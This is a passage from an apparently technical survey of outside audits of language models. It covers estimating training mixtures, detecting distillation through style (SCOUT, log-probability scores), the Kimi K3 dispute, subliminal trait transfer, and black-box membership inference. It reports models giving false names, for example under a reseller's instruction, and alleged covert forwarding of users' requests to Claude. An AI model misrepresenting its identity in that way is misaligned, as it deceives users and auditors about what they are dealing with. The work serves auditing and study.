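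That conclusion is probably too strong. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier on the six sources of RedPajama-1T, the dataset from which SlimPajama derives, with C4 and Common Crawl as separate classes. It was right 98.25% of the time, whereas a classifier that could not distinguish those two would be right at most about 83% of the time. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each source, far more than 5,000 documents normally contain, so a classifier trained on more text might recover part of the estimate. It would not recover all of it, because their seven-way classifier still confused the two sources in model-generated text.

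Like Mansour and Heckel's classifier, the method also cannot find a source that is missing from its list.

### Small sources disappear or swell

The overlap score gives little weight to small sources, where the relative errors are largest.

| Source and model | Published share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, LLaMA-1 (7B) | 2.49% | 0.07% |
| Stack Exchange, LLaMA-1 (7B) | 2.49% | 0.06% |
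| Wikipedia, OLMo-3 | 0.04% | 8.31% |
| Books, OLMo-3 | 12.60% | 3.44% |
| PubMed Central, Pythia-12B | 16.69% | 4.71% |
| NIH ExPorter, Pythia-12B | 0.35% | 7.54% |

The larger LLaMA-1 model and OLMo-1B gave similarly tiny figures for arXiv and Stack Exchange. A source that makes up 2.5% of a ten-trillion-token corpus contributes 250 billion tokens, yet an auditor using this method would have concluded that it was essentially absent. Mansour and Heckel's near-zero counts for the same two sources were informative because the same procedure had given roughly correct shares for a sister model that did train on them. An auditor of a commercial model has no sister model with a known mixture, and so can infer less from a near-zero count.

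It isn't clear why these sources vanish. A likely reason is that a neutral English opening seldom leads into the source code of a physics paper, so the prompts may steer the model away from arXiv.

The share of NIH ExPorter, a collection of medical research grant summaries, was instead overestimated, at 6.0% for the smaller Pythia model and 7.5% for the larger one. Some of the excess is probably text that the models learned from PubMed, a much larger collection of biomedical papers and abstracts. But confusion among medical sources can't explain all of the error, because the three medical sources together made up 20.6% of the corpus, and their estimates for Pythia-12B add up to only 13.2%.

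Luo and colleagues did better with toxic text that they had planted in small models' training data, at shares of 5% and above.

### Which shares is the auditor estimating?

The mixture can change during training, so it isn't always the single list of percentages assumed so far. In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of how developers choose these percentages, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) distinguish static mixing, which keeps the percentages fixed throughout training, from dynamic mixing, which changes them. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes up to six successive mixes. Web text made up 70–80% of the early ones. In one phase, the last 100 billion tokens concentrated the best material and were 20% instruction data.

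If a model's data mixture changed during training, an estimate could reflect the average over the whole run or lean towards the data used last, and nobody seems to have established which. Luo and colleagues applied LLMSurgeon to Amber at several points during training and found that the errors for web text and code varied widely before stabilising. They suspect that the developers had introduced the data in stages.

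The units may also differ, because developers often publish shares of tokens while a classifier labels whole texts. Suppose a book has 100,000 tokens and a web page has 1,000. If books supply 10% of the tokens and web pages the rest, books are only about 0.1% of the documents. A model that had learned these frequencies well and started each text as a new document would almost never begin a book. The effect may be smaller in practice. LLMSurgeon estimated that books made up 4.47% of the smaller LLaMA-1 model's data, against a published 4.48%. Agreement that close is probably partly luck, since the same estimate put the share of code at nearly twice the published figure.

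### Post-training hides the mixture

Post-training is the largest obstacle to auditing commercial models. All the successful estimates above come from base models, and Luo and colleagues leave a correction for post-training to future work.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose that post-training multiplies the model's tendency to write about domain $i$ by some factor $w_i$. The shares in the output are then

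$$\pi_i = \frac{w_i\,\alpha_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\alpha_j}$$

and the auditor knows neither the factors nor the original shares. If an assistant writes code in 30% of its free texts, the corpus may have been 30% code. It may equally have been 12.5% code, with post-training that made code three times as likely relative to everything else. No number of extra samples can distinguish these cases, because both predict exactly the same output.

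Post-training can greatly shift how often a model produces each topic. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a base model and its post-trained version each answered eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food...", fifty times. In every domain, the post-trained model's answers were concentrated on substantially fewer topics. Such concentrated output will underrepresent many other topics, including some that made up a good part of the training corpus.

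The gpt-oss models show how counting topics in generated text could give a misleading estimate of the training mixture. More than half of the texts that Kwon and Zou sampled from them were about programming or mathematics, compared with 22.7% for Qwen, the next-highest family. Post-training is at least as likely to explain this as the pretraining corpus. Of the programming texts, 68.2% were at an advanced or expert level, and many resembled problems from programming contests. Developers often use such problems in reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

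Post-training also changes how text within each domain looks, which undermines the label shift assumption. For example, an assistant's explanation of a program is neither GitHub code nor a Stack Exchange answer. A confusion matrix measured on human text therefore no longer describes the classifier's mistakes on model outputs.

*WARP* (2026) describes another method, for auditors with access to a model's weights. It estimates the fine-tuning mixture by comparing the released weights from before and after fine-tuning, with the help of a small set of test texts. The method needs both sets of weights, which rules out most commercial services. It also doesn't estimate the pretraining mixture.

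### Evidence from the tokenizer

A model's published tokenizer file can sometimes provide evidence about its training mixture, and post-training doesn't change this evidence. Developers build the list of tokens before they train the model, usually with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm splits a sample of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, producing an ordered list of merges. Many companies publish this list even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost.

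Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from this order. If the algorithm merged a certain pair at step $t$, that pair must have been the most frequent one in the mixture at that point. Write $c_{i,p}$ for the frequency of pair $p$ in a sample from source $i$ after the earlier merges, and $m$ for the pair that the algorithm chose. Then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

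In GPT-4o's list, for instance, a semicolon followed by a line break is the 52nd merge, which suggests that the tokenizer's training data contained a lot of code. Thousands of merges produce a huge number of such inequalities, which together restrict the shares to a narrow range. Some inequalities will fail because the auditor's samples differ from the original data, so the method selects the shares that violate them least.

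On tokenizers that Hayase and colleagues trained themselves, the typical error for a mixture of five languages was a few hundredths of a percentage point. For five kinds of English text and code, it was a little over one point, compared with about 20 for random guessing. For ten languages, the typical error rose to nearly two points when they counted pairs in Wikipedia but had trained the tokenizers on general web text. These estimates are much more precise than any made from model outputs. From the files of commercial tokenizers, they estimated that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English and that 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's was code.

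These are estimates of the tokenizer's training data, which can differ from the model's. Meta reported that about 82% of LLaMA-1's training data was web text and 4.5% was books. Hayase and colleagues estimated 11% web text and 23% books for its tokenizer, and they suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a separate sample. Developers also reuse one another's tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list from GPT-3.5's, so most of the list is evidence about OpenAI's data, not Meta's.

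## Can style show that a model was trained on another model's answers?

Post-training hides much of what an assistant learned from its pretraining corpus, but it also gives each assistant its own style. That style can help an auditor who suspects distillation, because a model trained on a competitor's answers should pick up some of the competitor's style.

### Telling assistants apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified which assistant had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It was right about half the time from the first token alone, because assistants tend to open their answers differently.

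To find out where the style lay, they altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Answers translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
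| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Vocabulary matters far more here than it did for filtered web datasets, where classifiers using only word counts were barely more accurate than guessing. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The results for paraphrases and translations are more surprising because another model had replaced the wording. The classifier must therefore have relied partly on what each assistant included and in how much detail.

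Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. A classifier distinguished between four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. But assistants from different companies are normally very easy to tell apart, so if a classifier confuses two of them, the confusion needs an explanation.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o

Mansour and Heckel found that answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are hard to tell apart. They gave seven assistants prompts from OpenHermes-2.5, a public collection of synthetic fine-tuning data. For each pair of assistants, they trained a small classifier on 10,000 answers from each model. It separated every pair fairly well except DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, where it was wrong 48.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much stronger classifier, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, still misclassified 30% of the answers.

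The two models were much easier to tell apart on prompts from two other collections, Alpaca and UltraChat. Sun and colleagues had used UltraChat prompts with the same type of classifier and the same number of training answers, and their error rate for this pair was 2.8%. Mansour and Heckel hypothesize that DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on OpenHermes prompts with answers written by GPT-4o, which would explain why the resemblance depends so much on the prompts.

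As a control, they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 OpenHermes prompts, so that they had a student whose teacher they knew. Before the fine-tuning, the strong classifier distinguished Qwen from GPT-4o with 97.4% accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy on new OpenHermes prompts was 79.8%. The known student was therefore easier to tell from GPT-4o than DeepSeek-V3 was.

The control shows that distillation can make two models this similar, but it can't rule out other causes. It also used OpenHermes prompts for both training and testing, so it doesn't establish whether a student resembles its teacher mainly on the kind of prompts it trained on, as the hypothesis requires. OpenHermes comes with model-written answers, so a developer could train on another model's text by using the downloaded collection, without ever prompting GPT-4o.

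Sun and colleagues showed in two experiments that style passes easily from one model to another. They fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another copy on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. When they fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. These two models became hard to distinguish even though neither had trained on the other's answers.

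They also left one assistant out of the classifier's training and checked which of the others it matched that assistant's answers to. It labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, but that isn't enough to show that xAI distilled ChatGPT. When they left out ChatGPT, the classifier labelled 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers as coming from Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic data. ChatGPT can't have learned from Phi-4, which came out months after GPT-4o. The classifier has to pick a name from its list, and similar answers don't show which model learned from which, so an auditor needs release dates or other evidence to tell.

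### Naming one teacher among several

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) treated the problem as identifying which of several candidate teacher models a developer had used to train a student model. Comparing the student's text with each teacher's was not reliable enough, and neither was choosing the teacher that best predicted the student's text. Grammatical patterns worked better. The method replaces each word with its part of speech, so "a careful reader" becomes article, adjective, noun. These sequences depend less on the subject of the text than the words themselves do.

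Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, turned this into a test called SCOUT, which needs access only to the models' text outputs. It sends the same prompts to the student and every candidate teacher, then counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in the answers. Each candidate's average counts form its profile. SCOUT then discards the patterns that all candidates use about equally often and measures the distance $\delta_i(S,T)$ between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the profile of candidate $T$.

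Raw distances can mislead, because a candidate with a very ordinary style is close to everyone. SCOUT corrects for this by comparing the student with the other candidates:

$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\bigr]$$

Here $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from $T$'s profile on the same prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. Suppose a student is at distance 0.30 from candidate A and 0.34 from candidate B, while other models are typically at 0.31 from A and 0.44 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. The scores are then −0.2 for A and −2.0 for B. Although the student is closer to A, it is unusually close only to B. SCOUT selects the candidate with the lowest score as the teacher, or none if the gap to the second-lowest score is too small.

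Jang and colleagues tried this on twelve public models that various groups had made by further training two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates in all twelve cases, on both mathematical and conversational prompts. It picked other candidates for the two base models that had not yet been distilled. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without seeing more of R1's answers, so a teacher's style can survive substantial later post-training. The evidence is narrower than twelve successes suggest, because all twelve models came from the same two distilled models and shared one teacher, which was always among the candidates.

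A harder test is whether a method avoids naming a teacher when the true one is not among the candidates. Jang and colleagues examined this with two sets of nineteen small student models, one trained on mathematics and one on conversation, and four candidate teachers. They repeated each test after removing the true teacher.

| Method | Students traced to the right teacher (maths, conversation) | False accusations with the teacher removed (maths, conversation) |
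|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18, 15 of 19 | 0, 0 of 19 |
| Grammar-pattern classifier from *Who Taught You That?* | 14, 11 of 19 | 11, 0 of 19 |
| Language model as judge (Mistral Medium 3.1) | 15, 12 of 19 | 6, 3 of 19 |
| Language model as judge (Solar Pro 4) | 15, 15 of 19 | 4, 5 of 19 |
| Log-probability method of Rawat and colleagues | 11, 13 of 19 | 3, 5 of 19 |

There were no false accusations in nineteen trials, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true false-accusation rate of up to about 15%. The cutoff for SCOUT's lead was also set using other students whose teachers were known. When Jang and colleagues set it without any students of the teacher in question, SCOUT's correct decisions on mathematics fell from 74 to 58 out of 76. An auditor of a commercial model would probably lack such students too. Adding closely related models to the list of candidate teachers also made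 the exact teacher much harder to identify.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, had developed the log-probability method in the last row. It needs an earlier version of the student as a reference, ideally from before the suspected distillation. For an answer $y$ by candidate $T$, the score is

$$\log p_S(y) - \log p_R(y)$$

averaged over the tokens, where $S$ is the student and $R$ the reference. It measures how much more predictable the candidate's answers became between the two versions. Without the subtraction, the method almost never identified Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, because some other candidate's text was simply easier to predict. With it, Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for all nineteen of their own students, and for seven out of seven public models distilled from R1. In one run, 32 training examples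 were enough for the true teacher to come out on top.

Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. The researchers detected 13 of 19 among their own students, with no false accusations when the cutoff came from students of the same teachers but five when it did not. The method failed completely on the public models when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without the long reasoning it writes before answering. Many commercial services hide or summarise that reasoning.

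Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose training history is unknown. R1 ranked highest as a teacher for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, while OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top for R1. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, R1 and the earlier QwQ model ranked highest. Taken literally, this would suggest that OpenAI trained gpt-oss on their answers, but both models may have learned from o1 themselves, and the only OpenAI reference available was GPT-2 XL, which is far too old to be a good one. Rawat and colleagues call the gpt-oss result highly uncertain and the analysis of all these models preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the work, so the finding about R1 would benefit from independent replication.

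### Other reasons why two models write alike

A developer accused of distillation can reply that its model picked up the style from chatbot text on the web. An auditor can test this by comparing the suspect with models trained on crawls from the same period that have no suspected link to the teacher. If all of them resemble the teacher about equally, web text is enough to explain the resemblance. Most chatbot text online comes from popular assistants, so a resemblance to a little-used model would be stronger evidence of distillation. If the base model is available, the auditor can also check when the resemblance appeared. In thirteen public training runs that Jang and colleagues followed, the student's resemblance to its teacher increased immediately after the distillation step.

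A shared third source can produce the same effect, as it did when Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues. An auditor can test for this by adding possible sources to the list of candidates, including older models and the answers in public fine-tuning datasets, but this works only for sources the auditor thinks of. It also runs into SCOUT's difficulty with closely related models, because an older ChatGPT model and its successor may write too similarly to tell apart. If one model writes the answers and another paraphrases them before training, Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify.

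Two developers may also reach a similar style independently. Graders tend to reward clear headings and polite openings, and reinforcement learning will push any model towards what they reward. To rule this out, an auditor should look for habits that no grader would encourage. Rawat and colleagues noticed that o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters far more often than other models. They replaced these characters with plain codes in a copy of o1's answers, then measured how much each model preferred the original. The preference was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students trained on o1's answers. It was close to zero for most models with no known link to o1, but reached 0.037 for one version of Gemma 3. An odd habit is therefore useful evidence, though an auditor still has to check how common it is in other models.

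The text already in a conversation can also change a model's style. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model write the first four turns of a conversation and another take over. A classifier flagged replies as not Claude Sonnet's, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of Sonnet's own. It flagged 97% of DeepSeek's replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when DeepSeek had taken over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, the figure fell from 87% to 54%.

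Tian traced this to imitation of style. Rewriting the earlier turns in a third model's style moved the replies towards that model instead. The effect lasted at least six turns. An auditor looking for distillation should therefore start a new conversation for every prompt and leave out example answers by other models. Screenshots of long chats are poor evidence, because the user may have pasted in text from the alleged teacher.

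Finally, the replies may come from a different model. Resellers of AI services sometimes advertise an expensive model and secretly serve a cheaper one. Asking the model its name doesn't help. Tian found that an instruction from the reseller could make every substitute give the advertised model's name. Tian instead sends the same conversation to the genuine model several times and ranks the suspect reply among the genuine ones by how typical each is. With four genuine replies for comparison, a reply from the genuine model would be the least typical of the five about one time in five. It would be the least typical in four consecutive turns only about once in 625 times.

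In tests on two closed models, this method flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of the substitutions after four turns. The baseline must share the session's conversation history. Tian also tried simple probes, such as asking for a random number. These caught every substitute, but they also flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations when the baseline came from fresh ones. The ranking method still requires trustworthy access to the genuine model. If the developer is making the substitution, an outsider has that access only if the weights can be downloaded.

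### Traits with no visible sign in the data

A student can also acquire a trait from its teacher that isn't visible in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up, in which they tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on these lists, which contain no reference to cats, will still sometimes name the cat as its favourite animal, and may begin an answer with "Purrfect!"

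Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Another group reproduced it in a small Gemma model. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of further training, but the paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

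Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models, which is the most important limit for audits between companies. A hidden preference is therefore unlikely to reveal that one company distilled another's model. The effect could matter more within one company's family of models. A developer that trains each model on its predecessor's output can't be sure of removing an unwanted trait by deleting every passage that displays it.

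### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. A week later, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, accused the company of stealing American technology. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that US officials alleged "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of several models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

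Most of the public evidence from outputs concerned what K3 called itself. According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, users reported that K3 claimed to be Claude. When the researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the opening words of K3's replies and let the model continue, it gave dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Claude models never give for themselves.

A model's statement about its own name is weak evidence of distillation, because an instruction or ordinary web text can also make it give the wrong name. Tian found that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* collects reports of a Claude model calling itself Qwen or DeepSeek, and considers Chinese web text the simpler explanation. K3's habit has been blamed on Fable 5, but China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) described an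 earlier Kimi model introducing itself as Claude in March, months before Fable 5 became public.

The dated identifiers are more specific but still ambiguous. If Claude never gives them in its answers, K3 can't have learned them by imitating those answers alone. Moonshot may have trained on records that listed which Claude model had replied, but K3 could also have learned the identifiers from public code that uses them to call Claude. The example points to Opus 4.5, not Fable 5.

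Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". This is a good argument against Fable 5 being the main source of K3's abilities, but it doesn't rule out training on older Claude models or a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which takes far less time than pretraining. Other AI experts whom Shen quoted called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected that officials had offered no evidence and that model output isn't copyrighted anyway.

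Anthropic's evidence came from its servers. In February, the company attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 23 million between May and July. It also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's replies as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, sent through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, extracted Claude's hidden reasoning from them and used it for training.

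If that is right, it undermines part of the evidence from outputs. A customer who asked Kimi for its name and read "Claude" may have been talking to Claude. Greenblatt's result is harder to explain this way, because a forwarded request would have produced a real Claude reply, without the dated identifier. Forwarding can also be selective. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did the same to some users who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. An auditor who tested only the ordinary chat page would have missed this forwarding.

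Server records can show who asked for what and how often, which no analysis of style can do. They are much better evidence than K3's confusion about its name that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but less direct evidence of what K3 trained on. Some of the 23 million exchanges may have taken place after K3's release. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, does not publish the records or explain in detail how it linked the accounts to Moonshot. Records can also miss cases, since Anthropic reports that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors.

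In the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They state that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train the earlier Kimi K2. The attribution section lists companies, models and capabilities, but doesn't compare outputs to support the claim. Anthropic instead says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus models, and doesn't mention Fable in connection with Moonshot.

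There is also reason for some caution about the agencies' dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The accusation against Moonshot could still be right, but this discrepancy makes it harder to rely on the advisory to determine whether Moonshot could have used Fable 5 in time.

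China's Ministry of Commerce denied accusations that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

An outsider could run a test such as SCOUT on K3, with several Claude models and their competitors as candidate teachers. A clear result for Claude would be better evidence than K3's statements about its name, provided the replies came from K3. The test probably wouldn't show whether the teacher was Fable 5 or an older Opus model, because SCOUT is least reliable at telling closely related models apart.

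## Can an outsider tell whether one particular text was in the training data?

One article has almost no effect on a model's overall style, so an author who wants to know whether a developer used it needs a test of that particular text. Membership inference gives each text $x$ a score $S(x)$, which should be higher for members than for non-members, and compares it with a threshold $\kappa$:

$$\text{classify } x \text{ as a member if } S(x) > \kappa$$

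The hard part is finding a score that shows whether the model trained on the text, since a text outside the training data may also score high because it is simple or covers a well-known subject.

### Scores that need log-probabilities

The earliest score for language models was the loss, the average of $-\log p$ over a text's tokens. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so a low loss is some evidence that the text was in the training data. But a standard copyright notice has a low loss even if the developer never used the page it came from.

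Researchers tried several corrections for how predictable a text is. One subtracts the loss of a second model, much as Rawat and colleagues did to detect distillation. Another divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text compresses well. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, ignores the easy tokens altogether. It averages over the set $E$ of the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

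$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

For a text of 100 tokens and $k = 20$, the score is the average over the 20 least likely tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text should raise those probabilities.

All these scores require the model's probability for every token of a text the auditor supplies, so an auditor who can see only the model's text output can't compute them. Some services return log-probabilities for the tokens the model writes, but the actual next word of the author's article may not be among them.

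### Estimating familiarity from samples

A model's probabilities still determine what it writes, so an auditor can estimate them roughly by sampling. SaMIA, which Kaneko and colleagues published in 2025, cuts the text in two, has the model continue the first part $M$ times, and compares each continuation with the true ending:

$$S_{\text{SaMIA}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{ROUGE}_N(\text{continuation}_j,\ \text{true ending})$$

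ROUGE-N is a standard measure of how many sequences of $N$ words two texts share.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, count only longer matches. For a continuation $o$ and a true ending $y$, their coverage score is

$$\text{Cov}_L(o, y) = \frac{\text{words of } y \text{ inside a run of at least } L \text{ words that also occurs in } o}{\text{all words of } y}$$

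Suppose the true ending is "the ferry left the harbour at dawn with nine passengers", which has ten words, and $L$ is 3. The model writes "the ferry left the harbour at noon with nine crew". The first six words match as one run. "With nine" also matches, but two words are too few to count, so the coverage is 6/10. A second continuation, "the ferry sank in the harbour during a storm", shares only two-word runs with the true ending and scores 0.

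Hallinan and colleagues usually sampled 50 continuations and kept the highest score, which would be 0.6 here. They reasoned that a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage it hasn't seen by chance, so one close match is stronger evidence than a high average.

A weakness of long continuations is that once the model has written "noon" instead of "dawn", as in the example, every later word follows from its own version of the story. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, avoid this by sampling one word at a time. Their method, SimMIA, gives the model the true text up to a certain word, samples the next word repeatedly, and then adds the true word before moving on to the next one.

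SimMIA also gives credit for near misses. It represents words as lists of numbers (embeddings) in which words with similar meanings lie close together, and scores each guess by its similarity to the true word. Let $a_i$ be the average similarity of the guesses for word $i$. The method then repeats the sampling with a prefix, made of several known non-members, placed before the text. If $b_i$ is the new average for word $i$, the score of a text with $n$ words is

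$$S_{\text{SimMIA}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b_1}{a_1} + \frac{b_2}{a_2} + \dots + \frac{b_n}{a_n}\right)$$

Earlier researchers had noticed that such a prefix worsens a model's predictions of members more than those of non-members. If the prefix makes the predictions worse, the ratios fall and the score rises.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, objected that SimMIA's average of ratios doesn't correspond to any probability and becomes unstable when a denominator is close to zero. Their method, WPMIA, tries to reconstruct the log-probability itself. From $M$ sampled words $\hat x_{ij}$ it estimates the probability of the true word as

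$$\hat p(x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(x_i, \hat x_{ij}) - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\cos$ is the similarity of the two embeddings and $\tau$ controls how quickly credit falls off. With $\tau = 0.1$, the setting for commercial models, an exact match counts as 1, while a word with similarity 0.8 counts as $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. WPMIA averages the logarithms of these estimates over the whole text. It does so three times: without a prefix ($\widehat{LL}^{0}$), after a prefix of known non-members ($\widehat{LL}^{nm}$) and after a prefix of known members ($\widehat{LL}^{m}$). The final score is

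$$S_{\text{WPMIA}}(x) = \frac{\widehat{LL}^{nm}(x) - \widehat{LL}^{m}(x)}{\widehat{LL}^{0}(x)}$$

All three estimates are negative, so the score is high when the non-member prefix makes the text much harder to predict than the member prefix does.

### Results on commercial models

Outsiders don't know which texts GPT-5-Chat or Claude trained on, so researchers guess from dates. Yi and Li built the WikiMIA-25 benchmark from Wikipedia text about events. They labeled entries added in 2015 or 2016 as members of the training data, and entries from March to September 2025 as non-members. The labels are correct only if each company trained on Wikipedia and stopped collecting data before March 2025.

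For commercial models, Yi and Li used 120 members and 120 non-members, each cut to 32 words, and sampled ten guesses per word. They instructed the models to return only the next word. Niu and colleagues followed the same procedure and reran SimMIA for comparison. The figures below are true-positive rates at 5% false positives.

| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-Chat | Average |
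|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaMIA | 8.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| SimMIA with similarity (Yi and Li's figures) | 51.3% | 29.2% | 21.2% | 33.9% |
| SimMIA with similarity (Niu and colleagues' figures) | 6.2% | 28.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| SimMIA with exact matches only (Yi and Li's figures) | 37.2% | 32.7% | 71.7% | 47.2% |
| SimMIA with exact matches only (Niu and colleagues' figures) | 6.2% | 30.2% | 73.3% | 36.6% |
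| WPMIA | 22.1% | 36.5% | 67.3% | 42.0% |

WPMIA averaged 42.0%, but its performance varied widely between models, with an AUC of 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat and 0.66 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its average was the highest among the methods that Niu and colleagues ran, but Yi and Li had reported a higher one for the simpler version of SimMIA. The two papers' results differ most on Claude, where SimMIA with similarity detected 51.3% of members in one paper and 6.2% in the other. The reason isn't clear. In other tests, Yi and Li found that SimMIA's results vary with the choice of prefix texts, but by much less than this.

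Small samples also make the rates unstable. After setting aside seven non-members for the prefix, Niu and colleagues had 113 left, and 5% of 113 is between five and six texts, so a few unusual non-members can shift the threshold considerably. However, WPMIA used only ten guesses per word. Raising that to 100 increased its AUC from 0.68 to 0.84 on an older benchmark with the open model Pythia-6.9B, so an auditor who could afford more guesses might do better on commercial models too. Even with ten guesses, WPMIA needed about 240,000 requests per model, which cost $78 for Gemini and $267 for GPT-5-Chat, or between 30 cents and a little over a dollar per excerpt.

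Hallinan and colleagues tested coverage on older OpenAI models using three benchmarks. BookMIA contrasts passages from famous books with passages from books published in 2023 or later. WikiMIA-24 contrasts Wikipedia articles written before 2017 with articles written after 1 March 2024. WikiMIA-2024 Hard pairs the introductions of Wikipedia articles from the end of 2016 with versions of the same introductions from 2024 or later. Results are given as AUCs.

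| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 (three versions) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | 0.84–0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| WikiMIA-24 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| WikiMIA-2024 Hard | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

They conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o resist membership inference better, which they take as a sign of improving privacy protection. Only the last row supports this, since coverage worked much better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 in the middle row. GPT-4o had probably seen more of the supposed non-members than GPT-3.5 had, which could explain the last row without any improvement in privacy protection. A 2024 introduction contains many sentences that editors wrote between 2017 and 2023, and GPT-4o's training data extends to late 2023, whereas GPT-3.5's ends in 2021.

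### Recognising the date instead of the text

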